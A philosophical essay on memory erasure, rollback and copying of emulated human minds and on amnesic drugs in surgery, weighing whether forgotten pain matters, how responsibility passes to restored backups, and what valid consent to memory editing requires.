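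If the erasure is perfect, though, the argument depends on whether survival is only a relation between states. A critic can object that it also matters how the later state came about. In an example from Parfit, a climber's companion shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked out, and later tells him what the shout was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but this is not a memory of hearing it, because it comes from what his companion told him.

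By this standard, a rollback could be fatal even if a perfect erasure was not. After an erasure, the emulation loves Omar's sister because it loved her a minute earlier, but after a rollback it loves her because the snapshot contains that love. The mind that was running a minute before the rollback contributed nothing, since the same emulation would have woken up if that mind had never existed.

This difference is real, but it can become too small to separate life from death. Suppose the operator's software compares the running emulation with the snapshot and rewrites only the numbers that differ. This is a rollback, because it restores the old state from the old file, and also a perfect erasure, because it changes only what the five months changed. A slower program might rewrite every number, including those that already matched. If survival depends on how the old state is restored, the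 emulation might survive the faster program but not the slower one, though the results would be identical.

Parfit also denies that an unusual cause makes continuity less valuable. He imagines an artificial eye that sends the brain the same signals as a natural one. Perhaps its owner doesn't strictly see, but what she has is just as good as seeing. Similarly, a rollback may be just as good for the emulation as a perfect erasure, even if it is not strictly survival.

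An interruption is not fatal in itself, since patients survive surgery that stops the brain's electrical activity. This answers another objection, that a rollback stops the emulation whereas an engineer could erase memories while it runs. An operator could also pause the emulation for both procedures, or replace its stored numbers between two steps of the simulation. A rollback is worse than a pause because the emulation doesn't resume where it left off.

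Someone who thinks survival depends on hardware rather than on mental states would still treat the two procedures alike when both take place on the same computer. On this view, Omar's emulation survives either procedure, but Shriya, whose old body is gone, died in the accident no matter how recent her backup was.

Apart from that view, the argument doesn't settle whether both procedures are fatal or neither is. It is natural to say neither is when an emulation loses only an hour, and more natural to say both are when it goes back to childhood. It is more plausible that the two procedures are equally close to death, and that both are closer to it the more they remove. An operator who wants to take five months from Omar's emulation therefore can't make this more acceptable by calling it forgetting.

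### Deleting a copy after an hour

Some sleeping pills prevent people from remembering what they did shortly before they fell asleep. In a passage that Speaks quotes, Parfit describes taking such a pill and staying awake for an hour, the second half of which he will not remember. If he solves a problem in that half-hour, he has to write himself a letter, as if to another person. He once found such a letter under his razor, with no memory of writing it. Speaks notes that people aren't terrified of taking such a pill, though remembering everything might be slightly better.

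A patient who takes a sedative before a minor operation may chat with a nurse for an hour and later remember none of it. Hardly anyone thinks that the person who chatted has died. Rolling an emulation back by an hour seems no worse, apart from whatever it suffered in that hour.

Suppose the operator leaves Omar's emulation running, starts a copy of it at noon, gives the copy a problem to solve, and deletes the copy at one o'clock. Bradley and Saad imagine the company that owns Emma doing this, with copies that run just long enough to solve part of a problem and report the answer. The company also rolls Emma back to states in which she works best, such as believing she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. They allow that a person may survive having memories erased, but they think that deleting a whole copy leaves nothing of the copy to survive and plausibly wrongs it.

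The deletion resembles the sedative in one respect. In both cases, an hour of experience leaves no memory, and someone with the same childhood, values and plans carries on. Parfit would say that the copy's relation to the original contains nearly everything that matters in survival, and that it makes little difference that the two briefly existed at the same time.

However, the sedated patient had only one future, and she still has it when she wakes up. At one o'clock, the copy and the original each had a possible future, and the deletion removes the copy's. If death is bad because of the life it takes away, the copy may lose decades, even though it lived separately for only an hour. The original's future might console the copy, but the copy will not experience it.

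The philosopher David Lewis's account of division strengthens this worry. He held that when one person appears to divide, two people were there all along, sharing the same life until the split. If so, the deleted copy was a person with Omar's whole remembered past, not someone an hour old, and its life ended while another person's continued. Parfit disputes Lewis's attempt to reconcile this account with the idea that identity is what matters, because sharing part of a life with someone, though a very close relation, doesn't make you that person.

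Deleting the copy therefore lies somewhere between forgetting and killing, because it destroys little that is unique to the copy but ends a mind that could have gone on. The longer the copy runs, the more of its mind is unique, and the less the original's survival can make up for its loss. After five months, the copy might have friends of its own, who would not accept the original as a replacement.

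An operator can often avoid the problem. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that could search private computers for crimes, report what it found, and discard its memories to protect the owners' privacy. If the inspector does the work itself and is then restored to its state from an hour earlier, it is in much the same position as the sedated patient, whereas sending a copy and then deleting it ends a separate mind. The two methods protect privacy equally well, so the rollback seems better. Where privacy is not a concern, the operator could store the copy to run again later instead of deleting it.

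### Promises, prizes and crimes

Restoring a person from a backup also raises questions about responsibility. Schwitzgebel imagines that in July, after her last backup, the first Shriya promised to give lectures in China. The second Shriya doesn't remember promising and dreads going. He thinks perhaps she should go if the backup is five months old, perhaps not if it is five years old, and presumably not if she is now a child. He also asks whether she should accept a Nobel Prize for work the first Shriya did after the backup, and whether a court should imprison her for a crime the first Shriya committed in July.

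He gives her a defence against the criminal charge. Suppose somebody had immediately installed the March backup in a second body, creating a second Shriya who then lived her own life. She would not be guilty of what the first Shriya did in July. The only difference in the actual case is that somebody installed the backup later, and a delay can't make an innocent person guilty.

Another difference, besides the delay, is that the restored Shriya receives the first Shriya's possessions. If she keeps the house because she is Shriya, she can hardly claim to be someone else when a victim seeks compensation. Even if she were only an heir, the estate would have to pay its debts before she inherited. The court can therefore order compensation without deciding who she is. It might likewise give her the money from a prize but credit the achievement to the first Shriya.

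Prison is harder to justify. According to the abstract of Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles*, weaker psychological connections between earlier and later selves can reduce both what a person deserves and how far past commitments bind her. The restored Shriya has most of the offender's character, but she doesn't remember the crime and never formed the intention that led to it, unlike a human offender with amnesia, who formed the intention and then forgot it. If Shriya had planned the crime before March, however, the restored Shriya would remember the planning from the backup, and a court could at least hold her responsible for that.

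A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's essay objects that the restored Shriya must be punishable, because letting her off would invite abuse. If the first Shriya didn't mind being replaced by an earlier version of herself, she could commit a crime, enjoy the proceeds and then restore that version to escape punishment.

Punishing the restored Shriya would deter the first Shriya only if the first cared what happened to her successor. Bostrom and Shulman warn that some groups of digital minds might willingly sacrifice their members for a common goal, and that the law might then have to target the group's goals or the minds' creators. Even if the punishment did deter, that wouldn't show that the restored Shriya deserves prison, just as an offender's love for his sister wouldn't justify imprisoning her to deter him. Courts could instead take away the proceeds and forbid anyone under investigation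 to restore an earlier state without saving the present one. If an emulation like the intruder who attacked Omar's emulation then rolled itself back, a court could still restart and try the version that remembered the attack.

Copies made after a crime, by contrast, all remember committing it. Sandberg raised the question of their guilt with Live Science but did not answer it. Bostrom and Shulman think that closely related digital minds may share responsibility, since they can resemble each other more than a human resembles her much younger self. But if an offender made ten copies of itself and each served a ten-year sentence, one crime would lead to 100 years of imprisonment in total. The reader of Schwitzgebel's essay suggests dividing the punishment among the copies, as long as the total expected punishment exceeds the expected gain from the crime. If an offender cared about all its copies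 equally, ten one-year sentences might deter it as much as one ten-year sentence.

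## Whether erasing the memory of suffering undoes the harm

A successful local edit would spare Omar's emulation the nightmares that followed the assault, but it would not change what the emulation felt during the intruder's ten-minute attack. Pain is bad while it lasts, and remembering it can cause distress for years afterwards. Erasure can prevent only the later distress. So anyone who thinks a perfect erasure leaves nothing to regret must believe that pain stops mattering once nobody remembers it.

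Some people believe that erasing the memory of suffering undoes the harm. The blog Conscious Entities (2013) describes a disagreement over whether terrible pain matters if the person then forgets it completely; the blogger thinks it does, and a friend thinks it doesn't.

### Dennett's amnesic anaesthetic

In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, Dennett (1978) imagined an anaesthetic that combines curare, which paralyses people without dulling pain, with a drug that later erases all memory of the operation. The patient would feel every cut but be unable to move or cry out, and would wake with no complaint. Dennett expected most people to reject this as a substitute for ordinary anaesthesia, even if it were cheaper and safer. He had met a few people who said they would accept it, and he attributed this to the influence of a philosophical theory that ties pain too closely to behaviour.

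A real patient would also have medical reasons to refuse. In *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*, Salis and Brenna (2022) explain that untreated surgical pain raises blood pressure and stress hormones, slows healing and can lead to chronic pain. Amnesic drugs may also leave implicit memories, which affect how people feel and behave even when they recall nothing. But Dennett's mixture still seems terrible even though he supposes it is the safer option, and the obvious explanation is that the agony is bad in itself.

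The same point applies to a patient who spends her last hour in agony and dies on the operating table, with no chance to remember the pain. If only remembered pain counted, that hour would have done her no harm. Hardly anyone would accept this, and it is difficult to see why the same hour would be harmless if she survived and forgot it.

Salis and Brenna define harm as a lasting fall in well-being below a level that a reasonable person could accept. Taken literally, this definition could exclude an hour of agony with no after-effects. They want a narrow definition because doctors who promise to do no harm must still be able to give injections. A limit based on the severity of the pain would also allow injections, without implying that brief agony is harmless.

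Forgetting could prevent suffering if it happened fast enough. Dennett mentions a hypothesis that some anaesthetics make patients forget each moment as it passes, so the brain never finishes recognising the pain. If that is right, these patients never feel the pain, rather than feeling it and then forgetting it. Rolling back an emulation an hour later is different, because it has already suffered.

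### Sedation and awareness under anaesthesia

Doctors already use a mild version of Dennett's mixture. When they set broken bones under conscious sedation, patients are drowsy and may wince or cry out, but cannot recall the experience even shortly afterwards. The web page *bias towards the future* quotes a man whose wife gave birth on such a drug. He was told, "It doesn't make it hurt less, it just keeps you from remembering afterward."

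Salis and Brenna defend conscious sedation as a compromise in which the doctor gives enough painkiller to prevent physical damage and adds an amnesic so that the patient won't remember any remaining pain. They know of no setting in which doctors use an amnesic without pain relief. Since painkillers have risks, including slowed breathing, the practice shows that patients may reasonably accept some pain to avoid a greater danger, but not that forgotten pain does them no harm.

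Patients sometimes wake during general anaesthesia. An estimated one or two in every thousand patients given a general anaesthetic later remember being awake. A national audit in Britain and Ireland found that three-quarters of these experiences lasted less than five minutes, yet 51% of the patients were distressed at the time and 41% suffered longer-term effects. Distress was especially likely when patients found they could not move. Preventing the memory could therefore do a great deal of good, even though it would not prevent the experience.

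Counting only the patients who remember waking misses those who woke but don't remember it. In 2017, Robert Sanders and his colleagues published a study of 260 patients at six hospitals that used the *isolated forearm technique*. An inflated cuff keeps the paralysing drug out of one forearm, so a patient who is awake can still move that hand. Shortly after each patient's breathing tube was inserted, the researchers asked the patient to squeeze. Twelve patients (4.6%) did, and five of them squeezed again to signal pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything.

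That is at least twenty times the usual estimate for awareness with recall, although the patients and methods differ too much for an exact comparison. A squeeze does not prove that someone was suffering, and seven of the twelve did not report pain. But if the other five were in pain, asking them the next day would not have revealed it.

### Giving an amnesic drug without asking

An anaesthetist who notices that a patient is awake can deepen the anaesthetic to stop the experience, and could also give a drug to stop the patient from remembering it. InSight+ (2014) reports Glannon's view that giving the drug without consent can be justified if it is safe and effective, because the anaesthetist is trying to prevent harm that nobody could foresee. Glannon adds that most patients would probably want the drug, and that there is no time to ask them.

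One of Glannon's examples involves emotional distress rather than surgical pain. A woman having a biopsy overheard that her tissue sample was cancerous and became very upset. The anaesthetist immediately gave her propofol, a sedative that can interfere with memory, and she later remembered nothing of the episode. *Fiddling with memory*, a reply to Glannon, says that propofol interferes only with memories of what happens after the patient receives it. This makes it puzzling that she forgot the remark, unless it was so recent that her brain had not yet stored it. In any case, Glannon's proposals for erasing established memories after surgery remain hypothetical.

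InSight+ objects that such a power invites abuse, because the patient might have heard an insult or suffered an assault. An injection that can protect a patient from trauma can also protect the hospital from a complaint. Dennett had already heard of a less dramatic version of the problem from a prominent anaesthetist, who told him that colleagues sometimes gave scopolamine, another amnesic, "to get us off the hook" when they suspected a patient had been awake.

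Glannon's argument is persuasive when the anaesthetist also stops the pain and uses the drug only to spare the patient. To guard against its use for any other purpose, hospitals could require the anaesthetist to record what happened and tell the patient afterwards. Learning that she had been awake would probably upset the patient less than remembering it. In *Minimizing harm via psychological intervention*, Shepherd suggests telling patients before surgery that they might wake and what it would be like. This respects their autonomy, could make waking less frightening, and would let them say whether they wanted an amnesic.

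### Why people prefer pain to be over

A famous example from Parfit seems to support the view that forgotten pain matters little. The editorial *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics* (2014) retells it in connection with anaesthesia. You are in hospital for an agonising operation that doctors must perform without anaesthetic. Afterwards, they give every patient a drug to erase the memory of it. You wake up unable to remember whether you have had your operation. In Parfit's version, you either suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today. Most people who imagine this case hope that they have already suffered the ten hours.

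We want our pains behind us and our pleasures ahead, which Parfit calls the bias towards the future. He remembers deciding on his tenth birthday that he would always save the marzipan on a cake until last.

The ten hours of pain yesterday seem to matter less than the one hour today because they are over, not because the patient has forgotten them. She knows she will forget today's hour as well, and she still dreads it. If forgotten pain didn't matter, she would have no reason to dread today's operation, and she wouldn't care which patient she was.

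Some philosophers doubt that the patient has a preference in the ordinary sense. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2007) points out that nobody can choose to move pain into the past, so it is hard to tell a preference for past pain from relief that it is over. The relief makes sense because she no longer has anything to fear or prepare for, but it doesn't follow that yesterday's pain was any less bad.

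The bias is also less uniform than philosophers have assumed. *Why are people so darn past biased?* describes an experiment in which people imagined being an astronaut whose food dispenser would serve their most disliked meal on one day of a ten-year voyage. The astronaut wakes up unable to remember whether that day has passed. Of 49 participants, 69.4% preferred the meal to be still to come and only 18.4% preferred it to be over. An earlier study used the same story with a slightly different question and found the opposite. The paper suggests that participants may have been trying to minimise the total unpleasantness, perhaps because they might still be able to change a future meal. Parfit's patient can do nothing about her operation, so his example may not reveal a general attitude to bad experiences.

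Memory matters more to adults than to children when they judge past experiences, and it reduces adults' bias towards the future (Lee, 2022). This suggests that people give less weight to a painful experience they can't remember. But someone who has forgotten an operation also can't reliably judge how much it hurt.

Anyone deciding whether to hurt an emulation and then restore it to an earlier state has to decide before the pain occurs. Even a strong bias towards the future would give no reason to discount pain that is still to come.

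### A painful experiment followed by restoration

Sandberg asked whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment if the operator then deletes the suffering version and restores a backup. Live Science reports that current views on self-experimentation would forbid this because some things are never acceptable for science. But Sandberg noted that ideas about unacceptable suffering and risk have changed over time.

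Unlike giving an amnesic drug, restoring an emulated brain and its virtual body to their state before the suffering would leave no implicit memories, injuries or new fear of laboratories. This would remove most of the medical objections to relying on amnesia alone. The main remaining objection is that the emulation still felt the pain.

Backups therefore help more with lethal experiments than with painful ones. Suppose Omar's emulation volunteers to test how a simulated heart fails after an overdose. The operator saves a snapshot, switches off the emulation's ability to feel pain, runs the test until the heart stops, and restores the snapshot. The same test would kill a human volunteer, but the emulation loses only an hour. The previous section's doubts about whether a rollback is a kind of death still apply.

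If the operator leaves pain switched on, the backup still prevents permanent damage, but the emulation spends an hour in agony. An ethics committee could reasonably relax its rules about lethal risk for emulations with backups, but it would have no similar reason to relax its rules about pain. It should first ask whether the experiment needs pain. A test of a new painkiller might need it, and the benefit to many patients could justify some suffering if the volunteer's consent is valid (see the next section).

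The restored emulation will probably say that taking part did it no harm, but this is weak evidence because it does not remember the experiment. An operator asking it to volunteer again could truthfully say that it had never complained.

### One hour of pain, run 1,000 times

Suppose an operator puts Omar's emulation through the same hour of severe pain 1,000 times, restoring the snapshot each time. The total hours of pain depend on which experiences count. The table gives the total under each view, excluding any later distress.

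| Which pain counts | 1,000 identical runs, all rolled back | 1,000 clearly different runs, all rolled back | 1,000 identical runs, last one not rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every experience | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only remembered pain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Identical experiences count once | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

If every experience counts, the operator has caused nearly 42 days of pain in total. Because the emulation never endures more than an hour at a stretch, it is spared the exhaustion and despair that 42 days in a row would bring, but each hour is still as bad as the first.

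If only remembered pain counts, the operator has caused no harm, provided he restores the snapshot after the last run. If a power cut prevents him from restoring it that last time, the harm rises from zero to one hour of pain, although the emulation felt the same pain in both cases. On this view, whether an hour of agony was bad depends on what happens after it ends.

The view that identical experiences count once is harder to dismiss, because it still counts forgotten pain. On this view, the first hour was terrible, but repeating it exactly makes things no worse. An operator could make the runs exactly alike by replaying the same inputs each time, but researchers would seldom want this, since they usually vary something, such as the dose of a painkiller. So even on this view, most series of painful experiments would cause far more than one hour of pain.

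### Whether identical experiences count separately

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) discusses a happier version of the problem. Alice is 21 and terminally ill, but her brain is intact. Scientists can scan it and let her live a good life as an emulation, sealed off from the outside world. They could run exactly the same life many times, or scan many dying people and give each one life. Kent assumes all the lives would be equally good and that no emulation would know about the others.

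Kent considers two intuitions about this choice. *Replication futility* is the view that repeating Alice's life adds no value. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker view that repeating it is less valuable than giving the same number of different people one life each. He finds it hard not to feel that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. He sees little reason to think it matters whether the lives run one after another or all at once, so if replication futility is true, it should apply to rollbacks as well as to copies.

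A serious argument supports Futility. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it may not matter how many times machines carry out the same processing. Kent also points out how hard it can be to count the machines. If you divided every wire in a computer lengthwise, it would be unclear whether to describe the result as one machine or several running in parallel.

In his 2006 paper *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom argues instead that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, not one. His argument assumes a universe large enough that every possible human experience probably already occurs somewhere. If duplicate experiences added nothing, torturing someone in such a universe would add no suffering, and preventing torture would remove none. Few people could accept that conclusion.

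Kent's reasons for replication inferiority are also weaker when the experience is painful. He thinks a universe full of identical Alices would be less interesting, but a lack of variety is not why people object to torture. He also suggests that it would be unfair to give Alice many lives and other people none. Applied to pain, fairness supports the opposite conclusion, because making one person suffer 1,000 times seems worse than spreading the same hours of suffering among 1,000 people.

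Almost identical runs raise a further difficulty. Kent argues that a brief change in the shade of one pixel can't make much difference to the value of a life. So if 1,000 identical hours of pain count as one, 1,000 hours that differ by a pixel should count as only slightly more. Defenders of futility therefore need a way to measure how similar two experiences are, and Kent knows of no satisfactory one. He warns that people could use such a measure to devalue groups whose lives seem alike, but suggests that any two human lives today may be so different that the problem doesn't arise.

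That may be true of whole lives but is less obviously true of an hour of agony, which can crowd out nearly everything else in a person's mind. Two strangers under torture might have more similar experiences in that hour than at any other time. It would be outrageous to count the second victim's pain for less because of that similarity. This doesn't refute futility for perfect duplicates, but it makes the view hard to extend to near-duplicates, which an operator is more likely to create.

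An operator who is unsure should lean towards counting every run. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that identical runs count separately and a 90% chance that they count once, the expected total is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or 100.9 hours of pain. Even a fairly small chance that Bostrom is right gives him a strong reason not to press the button again.

### How rollback could make abuse easier to repeat and hide

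A human victim of abuse may be injured, learn to avoid the abuser or report him. Amnesic drugs don't remove every trace, since the victim may still have bruises or wonder why she can't remember the evening. These traces sometimes stop an abuser from abusing someone again.

A rollback could remove all of them from an emulation. If the intruder who attacked Omar's emulation had also controlled its snapshots, he could have restored it to the moment before he arrived. It would have greeted him without suspicion, having learned nothing from the attack, and he could have used what he remembered of its worst fears against it. Repeating the attack would have required little more than computing time. On a computer that ran the emulation at ten times human speed, 1,000 hours of abuse would take 100 hours, just over four days.

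The emulation might notice that more time had passed than it could remember, but an abuser who controlled its clock could set it to hide the gap. A doctor or investigator would find no injury or unusual fear, and the emulation would sincerely but wrongly say that nobody had hurt it. Any evidence that survived would be outside its mind, in records of when the computer ran and which snapshots were restored.

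If pain matters when someone feels it, an abuser who restores an emulated mind to a state saved before the abuse doesn't undo the harm, and he also destroys his victim's testimony. He could cite the rollback as a defense if forgotten pain didn't matter, because it would then have cancelled the harm.

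## Consent before and after an edit

An abuser who wipes his victim's memory and a psychiatrist who wipes a patient's memory at her request could leave the same gap. The patient's consent is largely what separates treatment from a second assault. But consent to forgetting is unusual because forgetting changes the person who agreed and can remove her reason for agreeing.

### What makes consent valid

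Ruth's consent to treatment is valid only if it meets four conditions. She needs *capacity*, meaning she can understand the decision and reason about it. She needs *information* about what the treatment does, what might go wrong and what else she could try. She must be *free from pressure*, meaning nobody coerces or manipulates her. And she must be *able to withdraw* if she changes her mind.

*Therapeutic Forgetting* (Kolber, 2006) explains how American law applies the first two conditions. A doctor must describe the illness and the risks of the treatment and its alternatives, including doing nothing. Courts have no agreed test of capacity, but most require the patient to understand the essential facts.

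Kolber was answering Gilbert Meilaender, a member of the President's Council, who doubted that anyone could give informed consent to propranolol in the hours after a trauma. A patient may be in shock, and she can't yet tell whether the memory will torment her for life or become part of a story she values.

Kolber replies that medicine already accepts decisions of this kind. Some women with a high genetic risk of breast cancer have their breasts removed, although many of them would never have developed the disease. A man badly shaken by a car crash he has just survived may have to decide whether to have part of a limb amputated now to reduce the risk of losing all of it later. Kolber argues that if the man can consent to the amputation, he can also consent to a drug that dampens his memory of the crash.

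The comparison answers the worry about shock, but it works less well for erasure, because the man who loses part of a limb can see for the rest of his life what he gave up, and he remembers why.

Pressure to take a memory-dampening drug can be subtle. Kolber imagines insurers covering a pill more generously than psychotherapy, so that patients feel pushed to dampen memories they would rather work through. A city might require its paramedics to take the drug as a condition of employment. A driver who caused a crash might argue in court that he needn't compensate his victim for distress she could have dampened. American courts have rarely reduced damages because a victim refused psychiatric treatment, but Kolber thinks they may do so more readily as treatments improve. Ruth could still refuse the drug then, but refusing might cost her money.

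### Why erasure makes consent harder

Erasure makes it especially hard to inform patients and to let them withdraw consent. A psychiatrist could tell Ruth how many patients had slept better and how many had suffered side effects, but not what it would be like for her to live without the memory of the assault. She might still avoid the street, or drift away from the friend who sat up with her on the worst nights, without knowing why.

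After the edit, the patient would not remember why she had agreed to it. She might find her signature on the consent form, with a note in her own handwriting about the nightmares. She would then know she had had them but not remember how bad they were, so she would be poorly placed to judge whether she had been right to agree.

Most surgery is also hard to undo, but a patient who regrets an amputation knows what she wants back, and Ruth would not. Erasure removes the chance to come to value a painful memory. Kolber writes that people may at first keep such a memory only because they have no choice, and years later hold on to it willingly, as a kind of homage.

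Dampening causes fewer of these problems. A patient who disliked the effect of propranolol after her second weekly session could stop, and she would still know what had happened to her and why she had sought treatment.

### Choosing a future self that one cannot foresee

Yang describes the information problem using the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a *transformative experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like before having it, and personally transformative if it changes what someone cares about. Having a first child is an example. Prospective parents can't know beforehand how good life with the child will be, and becoming a parent may change their standards for a good life. Yang thinks erasing a traumatic memory is transformative in both ways.

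He uses this idea against an argument that people owe it to themselves to keep their memories. The argument compares erasure to smoking. In an example from the philosopher Schofield, a smoker who is enjoying her cigarettes can imagine herself years later with emphysema, and see that she would then be justified in demanding that she quit now. Applied to Ruth, the argument is:

1. People ought to meet the justified demands that their future selves would make.
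2. After an erasure, Ruth's future self would justifiably demand that Ruth had kept the memory.
3. So Ruth ought to keep it.

Yang rejects the second premise. Ruth can't know whether her later self would miss the memory or even care about having lost it. She could just as well imagine a later self who kept the memory, slept badly for another twenty years, and wished she had erased it. The argument therefore doesn't establish a general obligation to keep the memory or to erase it.

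Yang uses the case of Josh to answer the objection that Ruth knows what it is like to live without the memory, because she did so until three years ago. Josh is a journalist who went to war in search of glory and came home disillusioned and with PTSD. He remembers his earlier state of mind, but he can't be sure that erasure would restore it, or that he could become that man again. Ruth can't be sure either, because three years of living with the assault have changed her habits and friendships, and those changes would not disappear with the memory.

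Some philosophers doubt that people can have obligations to themselves. If Ruth owes herself something, she can presumably release herself from it, as she could release a friend from a debt. An obligation she can cancel at will hardly binds her. Yang replies that she can't simply cancel obligations that protect her basic welfare. He argues that if she could, other people might also be permitted to harm her. That doesn't follow, since a climber can accept the risk of a fall without permitting anyone to push her.

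Yang's advice to patients holds even if he is wrong in this dispute. He thinks Ruth mainly owes it to herself to decide carefully and with humility about how she might change. If she does, erasing the memory could be a way of looking after herself. But if she can't foresee how erasure would change her, she also has a reason to try dampening the memory first, because dampening is less likely to change what she values and she could still choose erasure later.

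### Freedom of memory

Kolber argues that the person whose memory it is should usually decide whether to change it. He writes that people have a deeply personal interest in controlling their own minds, which entitles them to "a certain freedom of memory". He describes this freedom as a bundle of possible rights. Ruth could dampen or strengthen her memories, and keep them private or use them as evidence in court. Nobody else could force her to forget, make her remember more vividly, or secretly implant a false memory.

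According to Trakas, the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz and the neuroscientist Martin Dresler defend a similar freedom. On this view, other people have a duty not to interfere, and unwanted interference should be a crime. Examples include a therapist implanting false memories of sexual abuse and police officers distorting a suspect's memory through coercive questioning.

The freedom to erase memories matters even to people who would never use it. Kolber suggests that people can identify more strongly with a painful memory if they have chosen to keep it. There is some evidence that more people want the choice than the treatment. *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories* (Nash, Berkowitz and Roche, 2016) cites a survey about a memory-dampening drug for victims of violent crime, in which 54% of respondents said they would want the option of taking the drug, but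 only 18% said they would take it.

Kolber does not think the freedom is absolute. In a later article, *The limited right to alter memory* (2014), he grants that people think of their memories as their property but denies that they may therefore do whatever they like with them. Liao and Sandberg's limits concern harm to others, harm to oneself and duties to remember. These limits restrict what Ruth may do to her own memory, but they don't weaken her protection against other people. If she had a duty to keep a memory (a later section discusses such duties), others would have one more reason to leave it alone.

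The limit on harming oneself is the hardest to apply. A man who erased the memory of nearly dying from a bee sting might stop carrying his medicine. But a rule against every unwise edit would leave people no real freedom. A sensible compromise would be for doctors to advise against ordinary mistakes and refuse only edits that would seriously endanger a patient or leave him unable to make later decisions.

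### Whether an earlier decision binds a later self

Families and doctors of people with dementia already have to choose between what a patient once decided and what she seems to want now. Suppose a retired teacher signs a directive refusing antibiotics once she no longer recognises her children. When she catches pneumonia years later, she doesn't recognise them, but she enjoys the garden and asks to go there every morning.

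Trakas outlines three positions on such cases. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended *precedent autonomy*, the view that a competent person's decisions about her critical interests keep their authority after she loses competence. Critical interests are her convictions about what makes her life as a whole a good one. On this view, the doctors should follow the teacher's directive. Rebecca Dresser objects to giving such decisions absolute priority, because doctors must also protect the vulnerable patient in front of them. Agnieszka Jaworska asks whether the patient can still value things. If the garden matters to the teacher as more than a passing pleasure, her present values deserve serious weight and may override the directive.

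Losing memories does not always mean losing the capacity to consent. Trakas reports that Carl Craver and Shayna Rosenbaum think patients with amnesia may still be able to consent to scientific experiments.

Ruth would be in a much better position than the teacher. Precedent autonomy lets an earlier decision stand in for one the patient can no longer make, but after a successful erasure Ruth could decide for herself as well as anyone. Suppose she leaves instructions that nobody should ever tell her what she erased, then asks her psychiatrist a year later. Since she is competent, precedent autonomy gives him no reason to refuse. But she no longer knows what it was like to live with the memory, as she did when she wrote the instructions. He should tell her that she once advised against finding out, and perhaps suggest that she think it over for a few days. If she still wants to know, he should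 answer.

### Approval after the event

People sometimes approve of a change to their minds that they never agreed to. In their first study of attitudes to such changes, Nash and colleagues asked 758 adults in the United States and Britain to imagine that they were severely obese and that a therapist had helped them eat better and lose weight. In the scenario, the therapist revealed months later that he had planted false childhood memories. Half the participants read that these were happy memories of trying foods such as asparagus and broccoli, and the other half read that they were memories of being sick after eating foods such as ice cream and doughnuts.

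The idea has some experimental support. Nash and colleagues cite research in which people who came to believe that spoiled peach yogurt had once made them sick ate less peach yogurt a week later.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the therapy's acceptability at an average of 3.93 if used on themselves and 3.78 if used on others. They rated it 3.48 for being moral and 3.47 for being ethical. Participants disagreed sharply, with the lowest possible rating the most common and a sizeable minority giving the highest. They rated happy false memories slightly better than unhappy ones, but telling them about the social costs of obesity made no reliable difference.

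In a second study, 240 people explained their views in their own words. Of these, 37% worried about harmful consequences. While 36% said that good results could justify the method, 32% said they couldn't. Only 10% gave the lack of consent as a reason against the therapy, although 23% said that consent would make it more acceptable. When asked about a therapist who never revealed the deception, 23% thought this would be worse and 7% thought it would be better.

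Participants were judging a therapy that had already worked. A therapist would have to decide beforehand, without knowing whether the patient would be grateful or harmed. A patient who is grateful afterward still has not consented, because consent requires a chance to refuse while refusing can still make a difference.

Some participants suggested that patients could agree in advance to a deceptive treatment without learning the details. This would be better than no consent, since the patient would at least know that somebody would deceive her. Deception might not be necessary, however. Nash and colleagues cite trials in which patients improved even though their doctors had told them they were taking a placebo.

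### A copy that tries the edit first

An emulation could get information that no human patient can. Suppose Ruth's emulation is considering erasing its memory of the assault. The operator could copy it, erase the memory from the copy, and have the copy report back after a month. Yang notes that human patients can try to imagine the result, study statistics or listen to other people's experiences. The copy's experience should be a far better guide, because the copy had the same mind as Ruth's emulation until a month ago.

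The copy can report that it sleeps well and goes out after dark, but it can't compare this with its old life, because it has forgotten the assault that explained the nightmares. The original has to make that comparison. The copy's satisfaction is also weaker evidence than its sleep, because an edit that changes what it values also changes how it judges the result. Suppose the copy has stopped phoning its sister and doesn't mind. The original now knows that this may happen, but still has to decide whether to care. In Paul's terms, the trial reduces the epistemic uncertainty but does not settle which set of values should count.

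Editing the copy also requires consent. Before the copying there is only one emulation, which can agree to the trial knowing that two emulations will later remember agreeing and that one of them will be edited. This is like agreeing to draw lots. Once the copy is running, however, it is a separate subject and knows that it is the one to be edited. The original can't consent on its behalf, because the original gets the information while the copy takes the risk. So the operator has to ask the copy again before editing it, and accept a refusal.

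The operator also has to plan for the end of the trial. Suppose the emulation agreed, before it was copied, that the operator would delete the copy after its report. A month later the copy is sleeping well and wants to go on living. It is competent, so the earlier agreement doesn't bind it, just as Ruth's instructions didn't bind her. So an operator who can't afford to keep both emulations running should not start the trial.

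### When an edit produces the agreement

Suppose Ruth's emulation refuses the erasure. The operator edits it to be more trusting and asks again, and this time it agrees. It can still understand the procedure and reason about it, so it may have capacity. It may also have the information it needs, if the operator has told it everything, including the fact of the first edit. It can call off the erasure at any time before the procedure starts. But its consent is not free from pressure, a condition that rules out manipulation as well as threats. The operator got its agreement by editing it, without giving it any better reason to agree. Consent should be a check on the operator's plan, and it can't be one if the operator can edit the emulation until it agrees.

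Asking the edited emulation whether it minds being more trusting would not help, because the edit may have influenced its answer. The operator would need consent from the emulation as it was before the edit, and that version has already refused.

An earlier intervention doesn't always invalidate consent. Kolber notes that the US Supreme Court allows the government, under strict conditions, to medicate a defendant by force so that he is competent to stand trial. Even if the force is wrong, the drug is meant to help him reason, and he still chooses his plea. An engineer might similarly calm an emulation that was too panicked to follow an explanation, though this would need its own justification. To check that the emulation could still refuse, the engineer could ask whether it would also accept a plainly bad edit, such as erasing all its childhood memories. If it agreed, the first edit would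 have weakened its ability to refuse as well as calming it.

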